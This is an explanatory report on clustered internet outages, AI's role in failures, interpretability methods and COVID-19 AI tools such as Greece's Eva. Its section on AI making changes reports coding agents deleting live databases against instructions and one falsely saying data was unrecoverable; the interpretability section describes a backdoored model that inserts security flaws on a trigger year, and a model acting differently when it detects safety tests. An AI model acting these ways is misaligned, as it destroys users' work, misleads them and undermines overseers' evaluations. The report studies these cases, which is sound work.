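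The explanations for the two biggest outages suggest other causes. The FAA's contractor was replacing old wiring, not fixing a security flaw. Microsoft's defect did come from a bad update that got past testing, but the update arrived in July and Microsoft has not linked it to a flaw found by AI. Chase's statement fits either view, because a hurried patch can introduce a software bug, but so can many other changes.

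Most of the experts consulted in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) doubted that the internet outages had a common cause. The security technologist Bruce Schneier thought people were seeing a pattern in coincidences. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said the outages had very little in common and were the kind of cascading failure that engineers have seen for decades. She compared them to a broken traffic light, which sends drivers into the surrounding streets until those are jammed too.

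Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. If major outages occurred independently at the typical rate, about one week in nine would have three or more. A cluster is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause, although this calculation ignores how large the outages were.

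The patching explanation for what happened at the banks and the NSA is credible but unconfirmed. These institutions know what they changed and when, so what they told Congress is some evidence for it. But they also have a reason to favour an explanation in which they were hurrying to protect the public. A published timeline showing which patch preceded each failure would settle the question.

Even if the explanation is correct, slower patching might not have been safer. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse. He hopes that the number of flaws will peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. In that case, the extra outages would be temporary and software would end up more secure. But if developers add new flaws as fast as AI finds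 old ones, the pressure to patch quickly will continue.

### Three earlier outages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. The update was a file that helped CrowdStrike's software recognise attacks. It made the software look for 21 pieces of information when there were only 20, so the software tried to read memory it was not allowed to access. Because the software runs deep inside Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

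CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected machines could not start up properly to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its customers' Windows systems were back online ten days later, and it then began releasing such files in stages. AI played no reported part in the outage, which makes it a useful baseline for the damage a conventional update can do.

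The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025 shows how conventional automation can fail. AWS rents computing power to other companies. Two of its programs kept the internet address of an important database in Northern Virginia up to date. One ran slowly and applied an old list of addresses just as the other was deleting old lists. This left the database with no address, and the automation could not correct the error.

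Engineers restored the database's address by hand in under three hours, but the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's rented servers lost contact with many of its machines. When the database returned, that system became overloaded trying to reconnect to them all. Networking faults followed. Amazon attributed the first error to a rare timing problem between two copies of a conventional program. AI agents that repair live systems could have the same kind of timing problem, because they would also have to act alongside other automation.

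Machine learning was more directly involved in the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025. Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model relies on a file listing the characteristics it examines. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries, which roughly doubled the size of the file. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that reads it, and the software crashed.

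The design of the AI system affected how quickly the problem spread, although the model did not start it by making a bad prediction. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could respond to quick changes in bots' behaviour. For a while, some of the new files were good and others bad, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped distributing new files and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked normally after nearly six.

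ChatGPT was among the services that went down. A company that used it as a fallback for another AI provider might have found that both relied on Cloudflare. The outage also shows that an AI system can spread a fault through its supporting data even when the model is sound. Cloudflare's remedies were conventional, such as checking its own files as strictly as it checks customers' data and adding ways to switch features off quickly.

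### When AI writes the code or makes the change

Cases in which an AI agent took the damaging action are easier to classify, but the known ones are small. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a project run by the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. It also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. In response, Replit separated customers' test databases from their live ones.

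In December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending failed in one region in China. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it caused a 13-hour interruption by deleting and rebuilding the environment. Amazon blames an employee's excessive permissions rather than AI, and argues that a person using any other tool could have done the same.

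Both explanations can be true. The agent chose a destructive action, and the permissions allowed that action to affect customers. Better permissions would have prevented the damage whether a person or an agent had made the choice. The harm depended largely on what the agent could reach. The same kind of mistake in a shared addressing system, like the one that failed at AWS in October, could have affected thousands of companies.

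Evidence about the code AI writes is harder to interpret than evidence about the actions it takes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI-written code might have contributed to the November outages, but no affected organisation has confirmed this. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, in which 81 per cent said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

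Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging software and benefits if companies worry about bugs. The figure also counts companies with at least one incident, so it is a poor measure of how risky AI code is. If a company makes 5,000 changes with AI in six months and each has a one in 3,000 chance of causing an incident, the company has an 81 per cent chance of at least one. If its human programmers made the same number of changes and one in 1,000 caused an incident, AI changes would be a third as likely to cause one, but the survey would still count the company among the 81 per cent.

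The leaders in Undo's survey estimated that 35 per cent of AI-generated code went into use before their engineers fully understood it. Most also said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem, which could prolong an outage even if AI hadn't started it. These are managers' estimates rather than measurements, and the survey gives no comparable figures for code that people wrote.

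Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, suggest that AI can weaken a company's systems without writing any faulty code. They blame "technical debt", the buildup of unfixed shortcuts in old software. In their view, the push for AI-driven productivity encourages companies to lay off staff and neglect maintenance. The people who understood the old systems leave, and those who remain have less time to maintain them. A resulting outage would look like an ordinary fault in an old system, so an investigator who looked only for AI-written code would miss the connection. They base this argument on their study of how technology companies operate, and do not trace any of the November outages to an employee's departure.

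### How often does AI cause large failures?

These cases are too few for a reliable estimate of how often AI decisions start large failures. Operators or their contractors have published fairly detailed causes for five of the large outages described here: CrowdStrike, AWS, Cloudflare, Microsoft and the FAA. None began with a decision by an AI model. But if AI decisions started 30 per cent of all large failures, a random sample of five would still include no such failures about 17 per cent of the time. Even if the share were 45 per cent, this would happen one time in twenty.

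The five are not a random sample, either. Cloud companies usually publish detailed accounts because their customers demand them, and Congress can question the FAA. Hanna and Muldowney doubt that other private companies will be as open, especially if an honest account would undermine their investment in AI or their reasons for cutting staff. This could hide cases in which AI was at fault. News coverage may instead make AI failures seem more common than they are, because a story about an AI agent that deletes a database attracts attention that an ordinary human error would not.

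The CrowdStrike failure happened in 2024, before companies gave many AI agents permission to change live systems. Evidence from that time is of little use for judging agents with much wider permissions in 2026. It is more useful for identifying weaknesses that already existed, such as updates that reach every customer at once and recovery systems that become overloaded. An AI agent that made a bad change could spread it along the same paths, much as the trading programs in the Flash Crash amplified a fall that another seller had started.

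Nobody has counted the large failures that AI prevented. When an AI agent detects a failing server and moves its work elsewhere, there is no outage to report. Patching a flaw that AI found may prevent an attack that would have closed a hospital. If AI caused two large outages a year and prevented five, the public record would include only the two it caused, even though there would be three fewer outages than without AI.

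Researchers could estimate AI's net effect on failures by comparing similar organisations that adopt AI at different times. They would need to know how many changes each organisation made, how many failed, how far each failure spread and how long it lasted. Data on near misses would also help, because large failures are too rare to reveal a trend quickly. Companies hold most of this information in their internal incident records, but they seldom share it in a comparable form.

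## Can interpretable tools help people manage this complexity?

Interpretable tools can help people find a mistake in an AI system before it spreads, and help investigators work out afterwards what went wrong. They are less useful for foreseeing a cascading failure, because people can understand every part of a network without knowing what the parts will do together. Foreseeing one requires a model of the whole network, and the tools people might use to build and check such a model are at an early stage. There is little evidence on whether interpretability makes cascades rarer, since most researchers study one AI model at a time.

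Researchers use the word "interpretable" for four approaches. Some build models simple enough for a person to read. Others leave a model opaque and explain its output afterwards. Others examine the components of a neural network to see what they compute. A newer approach uses AI to write an explicit model of a system, such as a supply chain, which people can then inspect and test.

### Models that are simple by design

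An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of building opaque ones and then trying to explain them.

Her best-known example comes from criminal justice. American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

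A short model also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

A computer finds such rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1 per cent of cases to earn its place. With 10,000 past cases, the search would keep a fourth rule that corrected 150 of them but reject one that corrected 60. The number of possible lists is enormous, so the search can be very hard, although the algorithm that Rudin describes found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

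Rudin says that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones for structured data, such as a table of ages and offences or of cables and repairs, although many engineers assume otherwise. But the COMPAS comparison may partly reflect the task. If a new arrest depends largely on events that no form records, a complicated model can't be much more accurate than a simple one.

In other cases, simplicity has reduced accuracy. Vinuesa and Sirmacek (2021), in *Interpretable deep-learning models to help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*, report that DeepMind's kidney-disease app was approved only after a simple decision tree replaced a more accurate deep-learning model. Because they favour interpretable models, they present this as an example of what interpretability makes possible.

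Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computing time and expert effort to build, and that companies can't easily charge for a model that anyone can copy. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well interpretable alternatives perform. This rule seems easier to apply to infrastructure, because a regulator could see how much performance an operator gains from an opaque model before deciding whether to allow it.

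Her argument works best for narrow predictions, such as which cable will fail next. It is harder to apply to AI agents that write software or read maintenance reports, because nobody knows how to do those jobs with a short list of rules.

### Explanations added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output after the model has produced it. One method fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs. Another changes or removes inputs to see which ones affect the output most, and a third colours the parts of an image that influenced the output.

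Tools that explain an AI system's failures in plain language can help people fix them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which a program translated a simulated household robot's failures into plain sentences with about 90 per cent accuracy. Inexperienced users became better at correcting the failures, especially when the sentence included a reason, such as an object being too far away to reach.

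A misleading explanation can be worse than none. Williams and Yampolskiy recall that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion at Three Mile Island. They think an AI system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives the wrong reason.

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. If a control room receives 200 AI alerts a day and the explanations are right 90 per cent of the time, about 20 alerts a day will come with a wrong explanation, and the staff won't know which ones.

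An explanation can also predict a model's answers correctly while giving the wrong reason for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS used race. Rudin thinks it may not have, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. Her other example is an image classifier whose coloured maps of a picture looked nearly the same whether they explained why it might show a husky or a flute. The maps showed which parts of the picture the classifier used, but not how it used them.

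Users can ask a chatbot to explain its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer, because language models learn to write plausible text (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Rephrasing the question can produce a contradictory explanation. Targeted training has made some of these explanations more accurate, but Barez and colleagues still treat them as hypotheses that researchers must test by other means.

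### Looking inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. A network turns an input into an output through many layers of numbers, called activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers commonly train a second network to separate the activations into "features" that each seem to represent one concept. They trace how these features influence one another, then switch some off. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, that is evidence that those features help cause the behaviour.

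Examining a model's internal workings can reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, a simple classifier that read the model's activations could detect when the trigger was active. Given one triggered case and one ordinary case, it would score the triggered case higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

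By 2025, developers were using interpretability methods on commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when its input looked like a safety test. Researchers found an internal signal linked to recognising tests and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it. They could do this without fully understanding how the model recognised a test.

Researchers disagree about whether this partial understanding is enough. Some work on whatever seems most likely to make future models safe, including methods that don't look inside a model at all. Others want to reverse-engineer models completely, because a dangerous mechanism could lie in the part nobody has examined.

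Complete understanding of AI models was still far off in November 2026, when Barez and colleagues published their survey of the field. Existing methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. Most methods for tracing a computation explain how a model chose a single word or word fragment, but an agent that repairs a server may produce thousands. One kind of tool needs thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the largest models have far more parameters. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

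### AI that builds a model people can check

AI can also help people by writing a separate, explicit model of a system instead of controlling the system directly. The best-funded attempt described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann revised in May 2026, describes three ingredients: a mathematical model of the system, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a certificate that gives evidence that the system meets the specification.

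Suppose a controller halves any deviation in a power grid's frequency every second. The square of the deviation then falls to a quarter of its previous value each second, whatever its starting value, so the frequency must return to normal. Mathematicians call a quantity that always falls like this a Lyapunov function, and it can serve as a certificate of stability. Finding one for a controller built from a neural network may take a long search, but checking it is much easier. An AI system can therefore search for the function and a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI.

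People still have to check the model and the specification. A proof that a controller keeps the frequency within limits is of little use if the limits are wrong or the model leaves out half the grid. Ammann expects this checking to become the main human task, and the programme is funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

The idea has worked on a small scale. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme, HACMS, in which engineers mathematically verified parts of the software for several vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. But the effort such proofs require has so far grown quickly with the size of the system, and the current programme is betting that AI will change this.

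Safeguarded AI has narrowed its practical aims since it began in 2024. It had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but cancelled that work in late 2025. ARIA (2025) explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme redirected the money to its tools for modelling and proof. It also initially aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

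ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy and transport. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Existing projects on physical systems will run to completion. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Ammann lists epidemiology and vaccine supply among the possible uses, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027 and most of its remaining effort is going into software security.

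### What people can do with an interpretable model

A person who can read a model may notice a wrong assumption before anyone acts on it. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Performance improved more when the researchers could see what a model was doing, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. They corrected these and tried again, and their most accurate models were simple ones.

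An opaque model can hide this kind of error for longer. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition. Researchers later found similar shortcuts in COVID-19 models. The error might not show up in tests at the same hospital, but accuracy could fall sharply at a hospital with different equipment.

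Interpretable models also make it easier to trace a cascade. Suppose a bad forecast passes through five systems before it causes a shortage. If each system follows fixed, readable rules and keeps a record of its inputs, an investigator can rerun all five and find the first output that its inputs did not justify. Language models don't always make the same decision when given the same inputs. If all five systems were language models and each repeated its original decision 80 per cent of the time, a full rerun would reproduce the original chain only about a third of the time. Records would still show what each system did, but not necessarily why.

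People may also learn about the world from what a model has found. Barez and colleagues point out that a network trained to play chess or Go may find solutions its developers never anticipated, which researchers could recover by studying how it works. Vinuesa and Sirmacek recommend a method that replaces parts of a trained network with equations. Engineers train a network whose internal parts they can separate, and a search program then combines algebraic formulas until it finds ones that behave like those parts. When physicists tried this on problems that included a simulation of dark matter, the equations worked better on new cases than the original network.

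Vinuesa and Sirmacek suggest using the method on a network that estimates poverty from satellite images, to see how much night-time lighting, roofing material and distance to a town each contribute to the estimates. This could help officials understand the estimates, but it would not by itself tell them how to reduce poverty. Bright streets may indicate wealth without causing it, so installing street lamps might not raise anyone's income.

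### When a clear model is wrong

A model can be easy to follow and still mistaken. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives the example of early astronomers, who accurately predicted the planets' movements for centuries with a clear but false theory that put the Earth at the centre.

Two readable models can also give the same results on all past data but different results when conditions change. Suppose a hospital has always had one nurse on duty for every five respiratory patients, and each patient uses two cylinders of oxygen a day. One model orders two cylinders per patient and another orders ten per nurse, so their orders have always been identical. Then an outbreak brings 200 patients, while illness among the staff leaves 20 nurses on duty instead of 40. The first model orders the 400 cylinders the patients need, but the second orders only 200.

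Interpretability would help here, because a manager who read both rules would know which to trust. With two opaque models, the hospital might discover the difference only during the outbreak. But reading the models does not always show which is right. A fall in infections may mean that people are staying at home or that many have become immune, and models based on either explanation could fit the same figures. To choose between them, officials would need new evidence, such as blood tests for antibodies.

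The same problem affects attempts to explain a network's internal workings. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained to perform one type of mathematical operation. One team worked out how the networks did it, a second argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. These networks were tiny compared with the models companies now use, so an operator should be wary of anyone who claims to have found every dangerous mechanism in a large model.

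Sarkar points out that too much detail overwhelms users, so the larger a model is, the more an explanation of it has to leave out. He does not think this makes large models useless, since much everyday technology works well enough without an explanation and producing one costs money. But he accepts that explanations matter where errors have serious consequences, as they do in most of the infrastructure that could fail systemically.

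Some critics doubt that looking inside models is worth the effort. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that for almost any practical purpose "it is probably better to do it without it". The survey by Barez and colleagues offers some support for this. It reports that current tools for reading a model's activations gave no clear benefit to AI agents investigating other models, which could learn as much by asking questions and observing the answers. The classifier that detected the hidden 2024 trigger is a counterexample, although the researchers who built it already knew there was a trigger to find. Barez and colleagues recommend using internal methods alongside ordinary testing.

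### Fifty sound explanations and a shortage

Even a complete and correct explanation of every AI system would not fully explain a systemic failure, because such a failure depends on how the systems interact. Sarkar compares this to the three-body problem in physics. Newton's equations describe exactly how three planets or stars attract one another, but no general formula gives their later positions.

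Suppose 50 hospitals each need 100 units of a drug this week. Each has an ordering model that correctly predicts its need and adds a 20 per cent reserve, so each orders 120. A manager at any of the hospitals can follow every step of the model and agree that the reserve is sensible. But the orders total 6,000 units and the supplier has only 5,200, so it can't fill them all.

The supplier has enough for every patient, since the hospitals need only 5,000 units between them. Whether anyone goes without depends on how the supplier divides the stock. If it fills orders as they arrive, the first 43 hospitals get 120 units each, the next gets 40 and the last six get nothing. Patients at those last seven hospitals are then short 660 units, while the other 43 hold 860 in reserve. If the supplier instead cuts every order by the same proportion, each hospital gets 104 units and nobody runs short. No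 hospital's model includes the supplier's rule for dividing the stock.

The hospitals' reactions could make matters worse. A hospital that notices it receives only 87 per cent of what it orders may order 138 units next time in the hope of getting 120. That decision is also easy to explain, but if all 50 hospitals make it, orders rise to 6,900 and each hospital still gets 104. The supplier may mistake the increase for a rise in illness, and a hospital that hasn't inflated its order will now receive less than it needs.

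A system-level tool would have to show total orders, the available supply, the supplier's rule for sharing it out, how hospitals are likely to respond to a cut, and whether their needs rise together. Suppose each hospital's weekly need is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units. The total will exceed 5,200 in about 0.2 per cent of weeks if the needs vary independently, but in about 24 per cent if the correlation between any two hospitals' needs is 0.3.

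An explicit model of the whole system could solve this kind of problem. Engineers could specify that every hospital must receive at least 100 units whenever the supplier has 5,000 or more. A checker would quickly find that filling orders as they arrive can break this rule. If the supplier instead gave each hospital its first 100 units before filling any reserves, proving that the rule holds would take one line, because 50 hospitals times 100 units is 5,000.

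The proof would hold only for the system in the model. If the engineers had left out care homes that needed 300 units from the same supplier, only 4,900 would remain for the hospitals and some patients would go without, even though the proof was still valid for the model. Building a complete model also requires 50 hospitals to share their orders, and someone needs the authority to change how the supplier allocates its stock. ARIA has funded research on part of this problem, including ways for one organisation to check another's proof without seeing its confidential data.

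The data-centre disconnection in Virginia in July 2024 was an example of this gap. Engineers could have read both sets of automatic rules, but the grid's operators had not worked out how the two sets would interact.

### Can understanding arrive in time?

Even a good system-level tool may detect a problem too late. The voltage dips in Virginia were over in a fraction of a second, so an operator could not have read a warning, let alone acted on it. Monitoring also cannot undo an irreversible action, as Nagaraj and Lee noted, so even a perfect explanation of why an AI agent sent a payment would not recover the money.

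However, people can also use their understanding of a system before it starts running. If grid planners had simulated both sets of rules together, they could have seen that repeated attempts to restore a line would disconnect the data centres, and changed the settings. NERC now asks companies to build such models. Engineers in the HACMS programme also proved that parts of the software were secure before the attackers arrived, so the security of those parts did not depend on anyone noticing an attack in progress.

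Ammann describes a way to combine preparation with fast detection. A main controller runs the system, a monitor checks that conditions still match the mathematical model, and a simple backup controller takes over if they don't. Engineers certify all three together in advance, so nobody has to make a decision in the middle of a failure. This works only if the backup controller can bring the system to a safe state. A power grid can disconnect part of its load, but a surgical robot can't always stop safely halfway through an operation.

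Preparation also becomes outdated when a system changes. If a company updates an AI agent every two weeks and a thorough analysis takes a month, the analysis will always describe a version that is no longer in use. It is easier to keep reviewing the parts that change slowly, such as protection settings on the grid, rules for sharing scarce drugs and limits on what an agent may do without permission. Engineers can often keep these parts simple even when the AI working within them is complex.

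## What happened when AI tools were used against COVID-19?

Researchers built hundreds of AI tools to fight COVID-19 between 2020 and 2022, and few proved useful. One of the clearest successes was Eva, which selected travellers for testing at the Greek border and whose reasoning officials could follow. Another interpretable tool, a rule for predicting which patients would die, was simple enough for a doctor to apply in seconds but did poorly outside the city where it was developed. Interpretability helped people explain a tool, question it and find its mistakes, but it did not make up for small or unrepresentative data or make people accept a method they thought unfair.

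### Choosing whom to test at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020 Greece needed tourists but could test fewer than one in five of those arriving, and new laboratory machines would have taken three to six months to obtain. Most European countries based their border rules on published figures for each country of origin, such as cases or deaths per person. Greece instead used a system called Eva to target its tests at all 40 of its entry points from 6 August to 1 November. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how Eva worked. It used reinforcement learning, which means that it learned from the results of its own earlier decisions.

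At least a day before arriving, each household filled in a form with its origin and its members' ages and sexes. Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country, and used the previous two weeks of tests to estimate how common infection was in each type. It then assigned the day's tests. Laboratories returned the results within two days, and Eva updated its estimates.

Infections were rare, at about 2 in 1,000 travellers, which made the estimates difficult. If Greece tests 50 people from a small country and one is positive, the raw rate is 2 per cent, but that could easily be chance. Eva therefore blended each type's own rate with the average across all types:

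estimate = [S / (S + n)] × average rate + [n / (S + n)] × the type's own rate

Here n is the number of travellers of that type tested in the past two weeks, and S sets how much weight the average gets in the estimate. If the average is 0.2 per cent and S is 300, the small country's estimate is about 0.46 per cent. A country with 100 positives among 5,000 tests has the same raw rate of 2 per cent, but its estimate is 1.9 per cent because it has far more tests. Because Eva calculates the average and S from the data, statisticians call its method empirical Bayes.

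Eva also had to balance finding current cases against gathering data on where cases might appear next. If it had tested only travellers from places it already rated as risky, it would soon have had no recent data on anywhere else and could have missed a new outbreak. It gave each type of traveller a score that rose with the estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty of that estimate, and assigned each test to the type with the highest score.

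Because results took two days, a type with an uncertain estimate would keep its high score, and keep receiving tests, until the first results came back. Eva's designers fixed this by lowering a type's uncertainty as soon as Eva assigned it a test. On 1 September, Eva tested nearly everyone from a country with 2.89 infections per 1,000 and very few travellers from one with 0.54. Without the fix, it would have tested only about 30 per cent of travellers from the first country and more than half of those from the second.

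In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as the same number of random tests would have found, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as tests targeted using published national figures. With fewer tourists in October, Greece could test 31 per cent of arrivals instead of 18 per cent, so choosing whom to test mattered less and Eva found 1.36 times as many as random testing would have.

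Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so these comparisons are estimates. The researchers knew how likely Eva had been to test each type of traveller and reweighted the results accordingly. If Eva tested 80 per cent of one type and random testing would have reached 20 per cent, each infection found in that type counts as a quarter of an infection for random testing. This method is standard, but the researchers who applied it had also designed Eva.

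Published national figures were a poor guide to risk. Bastani and colleagues trained models to identify high-risk countries from reported cases, deaths and tests, and most did barely better than chance. Reported cases typically lagged infections among travellers by nine days. Travellers to Greece also probably differed from the people tested at home, for example by being younger and wealthier.

It is less clear how much Eva protected people in Greece, because the evaluation counted cases caught at the border, not infections prevented inside the country. Exemplars in Global Health's *machine learning tool slowed the spread of covid in greece* reports that Eva identified about 40 per cent of infected travellers without symptoms, so about 60 per cent got through. Greece went back into lockdown when the tourist season ended.

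### How officials could follow Eva

*Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper by Eva's designers, explains their choices. The forms allowed more than 500,000 combinations of age group, sex and region, far too many for anyone to review. Eva started by treating everyone from a country as one group and split a country only when test results in one region clearly differed from the rest. If Madrid stood out, for instance, "Spain" became "Madrid" and "Spain except Madrid". Over the summer, Eva separated only a handful of regions and never split a group by age or sex. Officials could therefore compare a short list of places with what they knew from other sources.

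The designers also tested a popular opaque method, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. They trained it on 67,154 records, then added one invented positive case from a single country and trained it again. Estimates for other countries changed by between -81 and +504 per cent. One country's estimate had been above 3 per cent, high enough to prompt talks about travel restrictions, but the invented case from elsewhere made that country look much safer. The designers proved that Eva's formula behaves more sensibly, in that an extra positive case never lowers any type's estimate as the number of types becomes very large.

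Some officials thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries that looked fairly safe. The designers responded with a dashboard that showed each estimate with its range of uncertainty. Officials could see that a country with a moderate estimate and a wide range might have a serious undetected outbreak.

Officials also kept control of the most sensitive decision, whether to require a negative test before travel, which cut travel from a country by about 39 per cent. Eva suggested countries for the rule, and the government imposed it on ten. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early on Eva's figures kept out further infected travellers, equal to 6.7 per cent of those Eva detected at the border. *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions* reports that Greece shared Eva's figures with the European Union and used them at home to decide where to send mobile testing teams.

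The designers credit this transparency with winning officials' trust, which is plausible, but no officials worked with an opaque version for comparison. The experiment with the invented case shows that opaque estimates would have been hard to defend in a meeting with ministers, but not how many infections an opaque system would have caught.

Some of Eva's strength came from ordinary engineering. The laboratory plan used no more than 80 per cent of each laboratory's capacity, which left slack for disruptions. Officials preferred to connect each entry point to a single laboratory, so that a backlog at one laboratory would not spread to others. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta's *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* adds that the designers did not want one laboratory to process every test for a given type of traveller, because a breakdown there would have left Eva with no information about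 that type. They also built Eva in separate modules, so that they could have added vaccination status, for example, without changing the rest.

*Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, found that most studies stop at simulations. It identified no government that relied solely on reinforcement learning to decide on lockdowns or travel limits.

### A readable rule that did not travel

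In May 2020 Yan, Zhang and colleagues published *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, which aimed to help crowded hospitals identify the patients most likely to die. They used a machine-learning program to select three measurements from the blood tests of 485 patients in Wuhan: lactic dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release; C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation; and the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes.

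The resulting decision tree predicts death if LDH is at least 365 units per litre. Otherwise it predicts survival, unless C-reactive protein is at least 41.2 milligrams per litre and lymphocytes make up no more than 14.7 per cent of white cells. Yan and colleagues reported that it predicted outcomes about ten days ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Doctors in China could enter the three values on a website and get a prediction, according to the University of Luxembourg, where one of the researchers worked.

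The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds. Only 13 of the 110 patients in the test group died, so a rule that predicted survival for everyone would have been 88 per cent accurate. Other researchers later retrained the tree 1,000 times on different random selections of the original patients. On average, the retrained trees correctly predicted 86 per cent of the deaths in the test group, but the worst predicted only 8 of the 13. Their predictions of death were correct 70 per cent of the time on average.

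The tree did worse elsewhere. In *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*, Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues report that it failed in the Netherlands. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reports a test on 120 patients in India. The model was 88 per cent accurate for deaths but only 65 per cent accurate for severity, which determines the beds and equipment a patient will need.

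*Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a new model that combined the same measurements with age and sex and had a similar problem. The study evaluated the model by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The new model scored 0.91 on the patients used to build it, but 0.60 in one of the other groups, which was not clearly better than guessing.

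In *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, Ferreira (2022) suspects that the decision tree was overfitted, meaning that it had learned chance patterns in its training data. About 45 per cent of the patients used to train it had died, compared with 12 per cent of the test group, so it also predicted too many deaths. It was also trained on each patient's last usable blood sample. A sample taken shortly before death is much easier to interpret than one taken on arrival, when doctors need the prediction.

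These faults came from how the researchers had chosen the patients and samples, and they were not visible in the tree itself. Each branch made medical sense, because very ill patients do tend to have damaged tissue, inflammation and few lymphocytes. A doctor who read the tree would have had little reason to doubt it.

Publishing the rule did make it easy to check, because any hospital that recorded the three measurements could test it without asking for the original software. Researchers could not test models whose details were not public, so *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) had to leave them out of its comparison of tools for predicting how patients would fare.

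### Hundreds of models, few worth using

Gupta and colleagues tested their 22 models on 411 patients admitted to a London hospital in early 2020, of whom 115 died. Every model was a points score or a standard statistical formula, so a person could follow them all. The best model had an AUROC of 0.78. Age alone reached 0.76 for predicting death, and blood oxygen level on arrival reached 0.76 for predicting death or the need for help with breathing.

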